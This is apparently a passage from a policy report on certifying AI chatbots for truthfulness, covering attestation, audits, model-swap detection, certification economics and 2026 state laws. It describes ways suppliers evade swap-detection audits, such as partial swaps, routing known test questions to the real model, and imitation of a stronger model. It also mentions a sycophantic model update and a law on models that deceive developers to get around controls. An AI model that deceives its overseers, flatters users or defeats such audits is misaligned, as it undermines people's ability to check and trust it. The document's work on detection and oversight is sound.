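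Newer chips allow a different arrangement that uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that the computer's owner can't secretly alter. When the supplier loads the model, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and weights and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The pharmacy's app compares this fingerprint with the one on the certificate and connects only if they match. The pharmacy then has to trust the chip maker instead of the supplier.

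*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this protection slows a small model. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected system produced about 3 per cent less text per second and took 16 per cent longer to start each answer. That slowdown seems acceptable. Persuading suppliers to adopt the system is harder, since outsiders need to be able to inspect the software and obtain trustworthy fingerprints of the weights.

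Attestation would cover only what runs inside the sealed area. If the interaction database is on another computer, the pharmacy could replace it without changing the fingerprint.

A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer would remove the need to trust the chip, but Chauvin and colleagues reported in a 2025 study that generating one takes several minutes for a medium-sized model. Signing each answer cryptographically takes far less computation, but the pharmacy could just as easily sign an answer from an uncertified model.

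The remaining option is audits with penalties. Suppose a supplier saves $100,000 a year by secretly using a cheaper model, and an audit has a one in three chance of detecting it. With one audit a year, the penalty has to exceed $300,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. With four independent audits, the chance of detection rises to 80 per cent and the penalty needed falls to about $125,000. The pharmacy would lose its certificate because of the supplier's cheating, so its contract should let it recover the loss from the supplier.

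### Detecting a swapped model

An auditor without access to the supplier's computers can compare the model's answers with reference answers from the real one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token (a word or part of a word). They then calculate:

distance = average matches among reference answers + average matches among the supplier's answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets

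If answers match at 12 positions on average in all three comparisons, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If the supplier's answers match the reference answers at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To test whether chance could explain the distance, the auditor shuffles the two sets together many times and recalculates it each time. The original distance counts as a difference if it is larger than 95 per cent of the distances from the shuffled sets.

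The test detected a typical alteration 77 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, using 25 prompts and ten answers to each. The alterations included quantisation, or storing the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. On one task, Perplexity's version of a Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

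*Model Equality Testing* assumes a supplier that isn't trying to evade detection. Cai and colleagues found that when only 20 per cent of the answers came from a quantised model, the test did no better than chance. A supplier could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) mentions another trick, GhostPrint, which trains a weaker model to imitate the distinctive answers of a stronger one.

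Some of these hidden swaps would hardly affect customers. In tests by Cai and colleagues, quantising a large Llama model lowered its score on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, from 78.2 to 77.8 per cent. But the same change lowered a smaller Llama model's score on mathematics problems from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent, so an auditor can't assume that a swap is harmless just because it is hard to detect.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to detect partial swaps. The auditor runs the claimed model and measures how unlikely it would be to produce each of the supplier's answers. An honest supplier's settings, such as a higher temperature (more randomness in word choice), tend to shift this measure in the same direction for all the answers, so the method first adjusts for a general shift. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely and flags the supplier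 if there are too many.

With 200 answers, the method had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9 per cent on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. When a different model wrote a tenth of the answers, the method detected the swap at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such set-up, it never detected a 10 per cent swap and detected a 25 per cent swap only 7 per cent of the time. This is a serious gap because a supplier could easily substitute an old version. The method also needs the model's weights, so only the developer or somebody it trusts could test a closed model.

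With a false-alarm rate of 6.9 per cent, an honest supplier audited monthly would have a 58 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so an auditor should repeat a failed test before accusing anyone. A pass is weak evidence too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test by Gao and colleagues on shadow APIs, unofficial services that offer access to well-known models, and found that one service's "GPT-5" differed from the real one. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the result applies only to the questions asked.

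### Cheap alarms

Detecting that a model has changed is easier than identifying the model, because an auditor can compare its current answers with its earlier ones. Checking one model hourly by recording its word probabilities costs about $0.14 a year, but only 23 per cent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, return those probabilities.

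The 2026 method needs only a model's ordinary answers. At its least random setting, a model usually gives the same first word every time. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two first words are almost exactly tied, and the model alternates between them. Even a tiny change to the weights is likely to break the tie, so that the model gives only one of the words. Chauvin and colleagues found such prompts for 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints they searched. Sending five of them three times each every hour would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. In laboratory tests, a changed model looked more suspicious than an unchanged one 90 per cent of the time.

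Hourly checks produce 8,760 results a year, so even one false alarm in 1,000 would mean about nine a year. When the researchers monitored commercial endpoints, they counted only changes that lasted at least four days. This rule reduces false alarms but could miss a fault as brief as GPT-4o's.

An alarm can't show that the model was the right one to begin with, so the auditor has to record the baseline when the certifier tests the model. The alarm also has to run through the pharmacy's own account, because a supplier could serve different customers differently.

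### When to test again

The options differ greatly in cost. Suppose the pharmacy is allowed at most one false answer in 1,000. The zero-falsehood test then takes about 250 hours of human checking, or $15,000 if a pharmacist costs $60 an hour. Suppose also that the pharmacy edits its prompt every month and the supplier changes the model once a year.

| Rule | Yearly cost | How long a lasting fault could go unnoticed |
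|---|---|---|
| Full test every year | $15,000 | Six months on average |
| Full test every quarter | $60,000 | Six or seven weeks on average |
| Full test after every material change | $195,000 for 13 tests | Hardly at all if announced, indefinitely if silent |
| Checking 500 real answers a month | $30,000 | About a month for a large fault, much longer for a small one |
| Hourly border-input checks | A few dollars in fees | Days, but the alarm doesn't show whether the answers got worse |

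Testing at fixed intervals is simple and hard to dispute, but it can miss short faults. GPT-4o's sycophantic update lasted about four days, so a one-day test on a random date each quarter would have had roughly a 4 per cent chance of falling within that period. Checking 500 real answers a month would cover about 66 in four days, which would probably reveal a fault affecting one answer in 20, but not one affecting one in 200.

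Testing after every material change fits the certificate best, because such changes make the old result unreliable, but it is expensive and gives the pharmacy a reason to call its changes immaterial. A cheaper first check would reduce both problems. The certifier keeps the 3,000 questions from the last full test and the answers that people checked. After an edit, it asks the questions again, and software picks out the answers whose meaning has changed. A pharmacist can check 150 such answers in about 12 hours, for $750. The full test is then needed only if some of them are false. The yearly test would still need new questions.

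The certifier could therefore require a full test every year, the cheaper check after every edit or alarm, and a monthly sample of real answers to find faults that the stored questions don't cover. A change of supplier or a move into prescription medicines would require a full test straight away, because the old answers would be poor predictors of the new ones.

The scheme also needs a rule for the days after an alarm, while its cause is still unknown. Withdrawing the certificate at once would penalize the pharmacy for false alarms, but leaving it in place could expose customers to a faulty chatbot. The pharmacy could instead switch back to the version that passed, if its contract requires the supplier to keep that version running.

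## 2023 to 2026: voluntary labels or compulsory certification

So far the pharmacy chain has been free to decide whether to have its chatbot certified. Evans and colleagues considered both optional and mandatory standards. Under an optional standard, companies choose whether to apply for a certificate, and the scheme depends on customers who prefer certified systems. Under a mandatory standard, every system in some domain has to comply, so customers needn't look for certificates. The domain might be an app store, a use such as selling travel, or a whole country, with exceptions for people like researchers who study lying. A wider domain could bring larger benefits, but overregulation would also do more damage.

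### What a company's own word is worth

Without certificates, customers have to rely on what companies say about themselves. LexisNexis, for example, advertised its AI research tool for lawyers as giving "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said its own tool avoided hallucinations by relying on its legal database. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to three tools from the two companies. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of the questions.

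GPT-4, a general-purpose model, did worse than the specialised tools. The researchers chose questions that would test the tools' limits, so ordinary use may produce fewer errors. But a lawyer could not have learned any of these rates from the advertising. LexisNexis's claim might even be true on a narrow reading, because a citation can link to a real case that doesn't support the sentence before it.

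Such claims also hurt competitors with better tools, who can't promise fewer than zero hallucinations. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI market to what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", where buyers discount every seller's claims equally because they can't check any of them.

Publishing its own test results can be risky for a careful company. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that documenting a system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, competitors and people who sue the company. A competitor that says little avoids this risk. Investors also don't know how to reward the careful company. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73 per cent thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their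 own ability to assess the risks as good.

### When a certificate pays for itself

In theory, certificates can solve this problem without any law. In an invented example, five companies sell chatbots that answer tax questions, with error rates between 1 and 9 per cent. A customer who knew a chatbot's error rate would pay $100 a year for it, minus $10 for each percentage point. Since she doesn't know, she pays $50 for any of them, which is what they are worth on average.

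| Error rate | Price if customers knew it | Price without a certificate, once every better seller has one | Gain from a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $90 | $50 | $40 |
| 3 per cent | $70 | $40 | $30 |
| 5 per cent | $50 | $30 | $20 |
| 7 per cent | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| 9 per cent | $10 | $10 | $0 |

If certificates that state the error rate were free, the best company would get one and charge $90. Customers would then know that the uncertified chatbots didn't include the best one, and would pay only $40 for them. That would give the second-best company a reason to get a certificate, and so on, until only the worst had none. Customers could then work out how bad it was from the missing certificate. Economists call this unravelling.

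But suppose a certificate costs $15,000 a year, as the yearly full test did in the pharmacy example, and each company has 600 customers. Certification then costs $25 per customer, and only the two best companies gain from it. With 300 customers each, the cost would be $50 and no company would get certified. With 6,000 each, it would be $2.50 and four of the five would. Voluntary certification therefore works best in markets where each seller has many customers.

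The example also assumes that customers notice a missing certificate and will pay for accuracy. Evans and colleagues doubted that customers would care enough unless society already expected AI systems to be truthful. They also pointed out that some of the benefit of a truthful system goes to people who don't pay for it, because it makes AI more trustworthy in general. They compared this with corruption, which competition hasn't removed even though customers presumably prefer honest companies, and which varies greatly between countries.

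### Weak labels and lenient certifiers

Suppose a second certifier now sells an easy label for $1 per customer, and all five tax chatbots pass. If customers can't tell this label from the strict one, the best company has no reason to pay $25 for strict certification. Once all five have the easy label, customers learn nothing from it and pay $50 again.

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, call this kind of failure "symbol-substance decoupling", meaning that the certificate no longer describes the thing it certifies. Customers find it hard to detect because a chatbot's error rate is a "credence attribute", which outsiders can learn only from many observations or at great cost. Whether a company rewarded honesty when it trained the system is even harder to learn, because it is a "Potemkin attribute", which nobody can identify without inside information.

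Companies also have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as critics of the AIUC-1 scheme have warned. Cihon and colleagues recommend that independent assessors collect their own evidence and assess systems continuously, and that failing should seriously hurt the applicant's reputation or sales. But they note that a burdensome assessment can put off companies that would pass it. A voluntary certifier can't be very harsh without losing applicants. If it publishes every failure, a company that is unsure of passing may not apply, but if it keeps failures secret, a company that fails loses only the fee and can try another certifier.

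Compulsory certification doesn't remove the incentive to shop around for a lenient certifier. It could make the problem worse, because companies that would never have applied voluntarily now need a pass from someone. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of whether different certifiers reach consistent results. For chatbots, a supervisor could send the same system to several certifiers and compare the falsehood rates they report.

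Voluntary certification doesn't always fail. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, that found certified companies were more likely to have the required practices and that companies with those practices performed better environmentally. These are correlations, which may arise partly because cleaner companies are more likely to apply.

### Whether labels change what people do

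*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports the most encouraging experiment, though also one of the easiest to criticise. The study surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes situation, such as a medical diagnosis by AI, and one low-stakes situation, such as music recommendations, and rated how much they would trust the AI from 0 to 100. After learning about a certification label, they rated the same situations again with the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in high-stakes situations and from 67 to 73 in low-stakes ones. People also became more willing to use the AI.

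Every participant read about the label before giving the second rating, and no comparison group rated the AI twice without that information. Some people may have raised their scores because they guessed that the researchers expected them to.

Experiments that gave different labels to different groups found less. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let a financial adviser invest some of it. One group got an AI adviser with no assurance, the second an AI adviser certified by TÜV (a well-known German testing organisation), the third an AI adviser mathematically proven to work correctly, and the fourth a certified human adviser.

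| AI adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the amounts varied so much from person to person that a modest effect is still possible. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the certificate could have raised investment by as much as €10,000 or lowered it by about €5,000. The description of the certified adviser also stated that certification did not ensure that it worked correctly, and this unusually honest label may have cancelled the certificate's effect. Whether the investment later made or lost money had a much larger effect on trust. Chatbot users often don't get this kind of feedback, because they never find out that an answer was false.

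The certifier's reputation seems to matter too. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't change trust in an AI system but did raise it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. An unknown truthfulness certifier would therefore struggle to raise trust at first, however good its tests were.

A label's wording can also have an effect its issuer didn't intend. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) compared the two words in an experiment with 478 people. "Trustworthy" didn't change how people judged particular scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. A certifier that has measured only error rates has no evidence of benevolence, which is a reason to avoid "trustworthy".

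*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI system that flattered them. Some saw no label, some saw a plain notice that they were talking to an AI, and others saw one of two warnings, either about flattery or about its effects. The plain notice made no detectable difference. Both warnings lowered trust slightly. A typical person who saw one trusted the system about as much as someone at the 43rd to 46th percentile of those who saw no label. The warnings had only a limited effect on how much the system's advice influenced people.

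None of these experiments tested a truthfulness label. Scharowski and colleagues used the Swiss Digital Trust Label, which has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Its reliability criteria cover such things as keeping the service running. One of the 12 people they interviewed separately suggested adding a criterion for how often the AI had been right, and some feared that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". The label still raised trust in AI decisions about diagnoses, loans and jobs. This fits an older finding, which Tausch and colleagues describe, that an online seal covering business and security practices raised shoppers' expectations of product quality.

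The experiments also did not measure whether labels made people's trust better matched to accuracy. A useful label should make people rely more on a chatbot that is wrong once in 1,000 answers and less on one that is wrong once in 20. A label that raises trust in both by nine points does not help people tell them apart. To find out which effect a label has, researchers would have to test it on systems with known error rates.

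### The case for compulsion

If customers barely respond to labels, unravelling never starts, and the argument for voluntary certification loses its main support. A compulsory rule doesn't depend on customers' response, and it covers the companies least likely to volunteer. Evans and colleagues suggest that the worst offenders may care least about their reputation and do a disproportionate share of the damage. A seller who trained a system to exaggerate would not apply for a truthfulness certificate, so a voluntary scheme would mostly certify companies that were already careful.

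Compulsory certification also spreads the cost across companies. If only one company pays for testing, it has to raise its prices above its competitors' or accept lower profits, but if they all pay, they can all pass the cost on to customers. According to research that Cihon and colleagues review, companies comply more with mandatory programmes, although voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective.

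Evans and colleagues also argue that the cost of a standard should be compared with the cost of not having one. If people can't rely on AI statements, they have to check each important one, and the cost of checking grows with the number of statements. This argument is strong for a chatbot with a million users but weaker for one with 50, whose users could probably check its answers for less than the price of a full test.

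### The case against

For a chatbot with 50 customers, the $15,000 test costs $300 per customer. A compulsory rule would probably remove such a chatbot from the market, even if it were the most accurate. Large companies might welcome this, and Evans and colleagues warn that they could lobby to keep the rule expensive. A rule that is expensive to follow and cheap to evade would also burden honest companies more than dishonest ones.

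Loosening the limit from one false answer in 1,000 to one in 100 would cut the cost of the test from $15,000 to about $1,500. A regulator could start with the looser limit and tighten it later, as Evans and colleagues propose. They also suggest letting private regulators compete under a government agency that sets the requirements. Competition might lower prices, but the agency would have to stop companies from choosing the most lenient regulator.

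The free speech objection becomes much stronger when certification is compulsory. A company that disagrees with a voluntary certifier can do without the certificate, but under a compulsory rule it has to change what its system says. Evans and colleagues answer that the standard would restrict AI systems, not people, but they admit that the restriction could spread if people came to expect everyone to have an AI assistant confirm what they say.

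They give the example of a public health agency that wanted its AI system to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne. That claim was harder to verify than a car's fuel consumption. The standard allows the agency to add a caveat, but this might have made people less likely to act on correct advice. Under a voluntary standard, the agency could have given the advice plainly and gone uncertified.

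A compulsory rule also needs exceptions that a voluntary one can leave out. Some falsehoods protect people, as when an assistant hides a whistleblower's identity or a police system works undercover. Evans and colleagues would have most such systems decline to answer instead, with a few tightly controlled exceptions, such as police use under a court order. Systems with exceptions might still have to be truthful about when they may lie. Lawmakers would have to write these exceptions into law before anyone knew which ones people needed.

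Compulsory certification risks locking a method into law too early. Cihon and colleagues warn against rigid criteria, giving the example of a rule that requires AI systems to use a particular dataset even after better ones become available. If a legislature had made truthfulness tests compulsory in 2022, the obvious choice would have been TruthfulQA, whose multiple-choice version turned out by 2025 to be easy to game. A voluntary certifier could have replaced the test within weeks, but a legislature might have taken years.

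A legal minimum can also discourage companies from doing better than the law requires. Papakonstantinou and colleagues worry about this, and want regulation to set the minimum and certification to reward companies that exceed it. But they accept that a certificate has little commercial effect unless buyers, investors, insurers or regulators use it in their decisions.

### Between the two

Large buyers can make a voluntary certificate close to compulsory. SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data, spread this way. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, business customers began to demand an independent security report before choosing a supplier, and adoption grew without any law. Hospitals and government departments could similarly demand truthfulness certificates from AI suppliers, and they can read a full test report instead of relying on a badge.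 This would do little for online shoppers unless suppliers used the same certified system for both kinds of customer.

For individual shoppers, the nearest equivalent is a platform that admits only certified systems. Certification would be compulsory for sellers there, but they could sell elsewhere. A platform might be a good place to try out a compulsory rule, because it can change its rules faster than a parliament can. Insurance discounts put less pressure on companies, since they only make a certificate cheaper for those that already want insurance, and insurers care mainly about falsehoods that lead to claims.

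Governments can also reward certification without requiring it. Cihon and colleagues mention tax credits, which would help the makers of small tax chatbots most if the credit covered a fixed share of the test's cost. They also mention liability law. For example, a legislature could have courts presume that a certified company had taken reasonable care. If a company expected to pay $100,000 a year in claims and the presumption halved this, the certificate would be worth $50,000 a year to it even if no customer noticed the label.

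A legal presumption in favor of certified companies would solve weak demand for certification, but it might harm customers. If Air Canada had held a certificate and had the benefit of such a presumption, it might have defeated the grieving passenger's claim, leaving him to bear the cost of its chatbot's mistake. The presumption would also make lenient certifiers more attractive, because an easy certificate would give a company the same protection as a strict one. A legislature could limit the damage by letting customers rebut the presumption with evidence, and by ending it when the company changes its system or ignores a reported falsehood.

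Another possibility is to require testing without requiring a pass. Every company in a domain would have to publish an independently measured falsehood rate and abstention rate, and customers would decide what was good enough. Nobody would have to choose a limit in advance, and companies with bad results couldn't hide them by not applying. Small companies would still have to pay for the test, and the experiments on labels give little reason to think that ordinary customers would use the numbers, though business buyers, journalists and insurers probably would.

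A compulsory pass mark is easiest to defend where false answers can seriously hurt people and evaluators can check the facts, as with drug interactions. For a general-purpose assistant, the same rule would be far more expensive to enforce and would raise disputes about who decides what is true.

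## 2024 to 2026: who might run certification, and who has started

As of October 2026, no public or private body appears to certify AI systems as truthful. The audit laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026 don't create one. AIUC-1 certification is still the closest thing a company can buy, and it requires hallucination testing but doesn't set a maximum hallucination rate.

Several kinds of organisation could run certification. A certifier needs access to the systems it tests, staff who can tell whether an answer is true, and a steady income. It should be independent of developers, who want their systems to pass, and of governments, which care what chatbots say about them. Without legal power, it can only certify companies that cooperate.

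### Government institutes

The United States and Britain both have government institutes that test advanced AI models. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the British one is the AI Security Institute, where Cooney and colleagues studied lie detectors. Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on developers' fees. Their staff know how to test models, but to certify truthfulness they would probably also have to hire experts such as pharmacists and tax lawyers.

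Their access depends on developers' agreement. In 2024 the American institute, under its earlier name, agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their systems. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) called this the closest existing example of the outside access it wanted. An executive order of June 2026 asks for a month with advanced models before their release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order is mainly about cybersecurity, and the government has kept the framework for the reviews confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the framework. Secrecy may make sense for hacking tests, but a truthfulness certificate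 is of little use to customers who can't find out what it required.

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein et al., 2024) compares nine audit regimes from high-risk industries. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to the model's internals, and that private evaluators do other work under public oversight. The reasons are the risks of advanced AI, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of verifying developers' claims. These reasons apply only weakly to most truthfulness tests. Counting the pharmacy chatbot's false answers requires little more than the app and reveals few trade secrets. Checking its honesty with probes requires access to the model's internals, so the reasons apply more strongly there.

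Stein and colleagues also estimate that public bodies may need hundreds of employees to audit AI in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU, as they do in nuclear safety. Truthfulness testing could need a similar number. If a country had 1,000 chatbots in risky fields and each took the 250-hour test once a year, marking would take 250,000 hours, or the work of about 150 full-time staff, not counting those who investigate complaints.

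A government certifier would also be exposed to politics. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The order comes closer to a truthfulness requirement than any of the 2026 measures, but it is a purchasing rule, not a certification scheme. Officials who apply it must decide what counts as neutral as well as what counts as accurate.

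### Private certifiers, industry groups and nonprofits

BSI and UL Solutions know how to run certification schemes, and audit firms such as Schellman know how to examine a company's records. Marking thousands of open-ended answers would be new to most of them, but they could hire experts to do it. Their main weakness is that applicants usually choose and pay them.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of third-party audits, suggests that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay the auditor. If five companies selling tax chatbots paid into a fund that assigned each a certifier, none could pick a lenient one. The fund would have to be compulsory, because the company with the worst chatbot would have no reason to join.

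Developers might give an industry consortium better access than they would give outsiders, and its members' engineers would understand the models. But every member would benefit from an easy standard. The Forum on Information and Democracy worries about industry influence even at established standards bodies, some of which let companies take part directly. Experts told the Forum that ISO has no rules on who sits in its national delegations, so industry can dominate them. An industry group can do more neutral jobs, such as keeping a public register of certificates, as the Cloud Security Alliance does for AIUC-1.

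Nonprofit evaluators have no product to protect. METR is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes outside audits of AI companies. But nonprofit evaluators have trouble getting the access they need, as did the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. A company may also not invite an evaluator back after it publishes an embarrassing report.

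This matters much less for products that anyone can use, such as the pharmacy's chatbot. A nonprofit could test the chatbot, acting as the consumer group that Evans and colleagues suggested, but it would need the pharmacy's cooperation to confirm which version it had tested.

### Crowds, markets and AI judges

A single company or government would find it hard to control a large group of volunteer editors or a prediction market. But neither the volunteers nor the market could do the certifier's whole job, which includes signing contracts, testing unreleased systems and checking that the pharmacy hasn't swapped its model. They are better suited to helping a certifier decide what is true. For example, volunteers could publicly write and correct the answer key for drug interactions, and a market could put probabilities on disputed forecasts.

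A panel of AI judges would be the cheapest method and could grade every answer, but the judges might make the same mistakes as each other. If the companies being tested also built the judges, the panel would not be independent.

| Candidate | Access to models | Expertise | Independent of developers | Independent of government | Funding | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | By agreement, sometimes before release | Strong on testing models, weaker on subjects such as medicine | Yes | No | Taxes | Little now, but a legislature could grant it |
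| Private certifiers and audit firms | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on procedures and records | Doubtful if the applicant chooses and pays | Mostly | Fees | None, unless a law requires their certificates |
| Industry consortia | Probably the best | Strong on the models | No | Mostly | Members | None |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Public products, or by invitation | Strong, but with few staff | Mostly, though they rely on developers for access | Mostly | Donations and grants | None |
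| Crowds, markets and AI judges | Public answers only | Uneven | Yes for crowds, often not for AI judges | Yes | Volunteers or subsidies | None |

The most workable arrangement seems to be one in which private or nonprofit laboratories run the tests, someone other than the applicant chooses the laboratory, and a public body checks the laboratories' work. This would keep officials from judging individual answers, although they could still influence the results through their choice of laboratories.

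### Who would check the certifiers

One model for the public body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. It inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies. *Outsider Oversight* recommends a similar board for AI, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. The board could make companies change auditors regularly, stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, and discipline auditors who break the rules.

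Manheim and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that simply publishing more audit standards can do harm, because the standards are inconsistent and people ignore them. They want a permanent board that keeps audit methods up to date.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an oversight body that could accredit auditors, withdraw their credentials and fine them for serious violations. It also suggests having a second auditor with the same access repeat an audit, which would suit truthfulness well. Suppose a laboratory checks 2,995 answers from the pharmacy's chatbot and finds no falsehoods, and a second laboratory checks 2,995 others and finds nine. If both marked equally strictly, each falsehood was equally likely to turn up in either sample, so the chance that all nine would land in the second is 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. The board would have good reason to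 ask how the first laboratory marked its answers. The repeat audit would take another 250 hours, so the board could do it for a few randomly chosen certificates each year.

A board would still have to choose the standard. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes that experts disagree about how to define fairness mathematically, and that anyone who writes audit criteria has to deal with such disagreements. A board certifying truthfulness would likewise have to choose between the two tests for negligence and set a threshold. The paper also warns that New York City's bias-audit law gives auditors a reason to meet only the regulation's minimum independence requirements. An audit that looks rigorous can then distract from the harm it was supposed to prevent, or even excuse it, which critics call "audit-washing".

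Another difficulty, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, is that standards usually change over years while AI capabilities change within months. The paper predicts that pressure from customers, investors and insurers will fill some of the gap until formal requirements exist.

### A label modelled on Fairtrade

In September 2024 the Forum on Information and Democracy, which implements an international partnership that 54 states have endorsed, proposed a voluntary label for "public interest AI", modelled on Fairtrade. The label would cover systems that people use directly, and the company providing the system would apply for it. A pharmacy could therefore seek a label for its chatbot even if another company built the model.

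To be certified, the pharmacy would first assess itself against the criteria, mainly to learn what it needed to change. An independent certifier would then examine the pharmacy and its chatbot, and award the label only if they passed. The certifier would need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products. A nonprofit with 50 per cent representation from the Global South would run the scheme, and industry and governments would have at most a symbolic role. Fees from certified companies could fund the scheme.

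The Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders launched to recognise ethical journalism, uses the same two steps. It has 130 criteria and, by 2024, included more than 1,700 media outlets in 100 countries. This suggests that a two-step scheme can grow quite large, though the Initiative assesses a newsroom's practices, not whether each article is true.

Most of the Forum's criteria also concern how the company behaves, including its commitment to human rights, working conditions, environmental impact and protection of whistleblowers. Accuracy appears only in a requirement that the company publish regular assessments of bias, discrimination and "inaccuracies" in different languages and cultures. The criteria set no maximum error rate, so a chatbot that was often wrong could apparently earn the label if its provider reported this openly.

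The Forum left out safety, cybersecurity and risk management to keep the label narrow, following the OECD's advice that a certification scheme should address one specific issue. Truthfulness could be such an issue. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit scheme launched in January 2024, already offers a narrow AI label that certifies companies for respecting creators' rights in their training data. A truthfulness label would cost more to run, because the certifier would have to test answers as well as check where the data came from.

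Voluntary labels may also stay small. The Forest Stewardship Council's label, one of the best known, covers about 5 per cent of the world's forests, and the Forum accepts that Fairtrade is still partly a niche product. The Forum called its proposal exploratory and invited others to put it into practice, but nobody appears to have done so.

### The Illinois audits and the White House accord

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers. (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the governor's signature to 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates it to 7 July.) From 1 January 2028, the law, SB 315, requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million,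 including their affiliates' revenue.

Some of the rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would suit a truthfulness scheme. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins put the civil penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

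The audit covers only whether the developer follows the Act's rules on catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, serious crime by the model or loss of control over it. A chatbot giving thousands of customers the wrong advice about a medicine would almost certainly not meet this definition.

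A few of the Act's provisions touch on dishonesty. A model that swindled people out of more than $1 billion in one incident, without meaningful human supervision, could count as a catastrophic risk, because the Act's list of crimes includes theft by false pretence. Developers must also report within 72 hours if a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The Act bars the companies themselves from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their own safety frameworks.

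According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, California's and New York's earlier frontier AI laws also concentrate on the most severe harms. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a misled customer couldn't sue under it.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed another agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which appears to involve checking whether a model's answers are true. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, so a company could ignore its auditor's findings without breaking the law.

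### California's two laws

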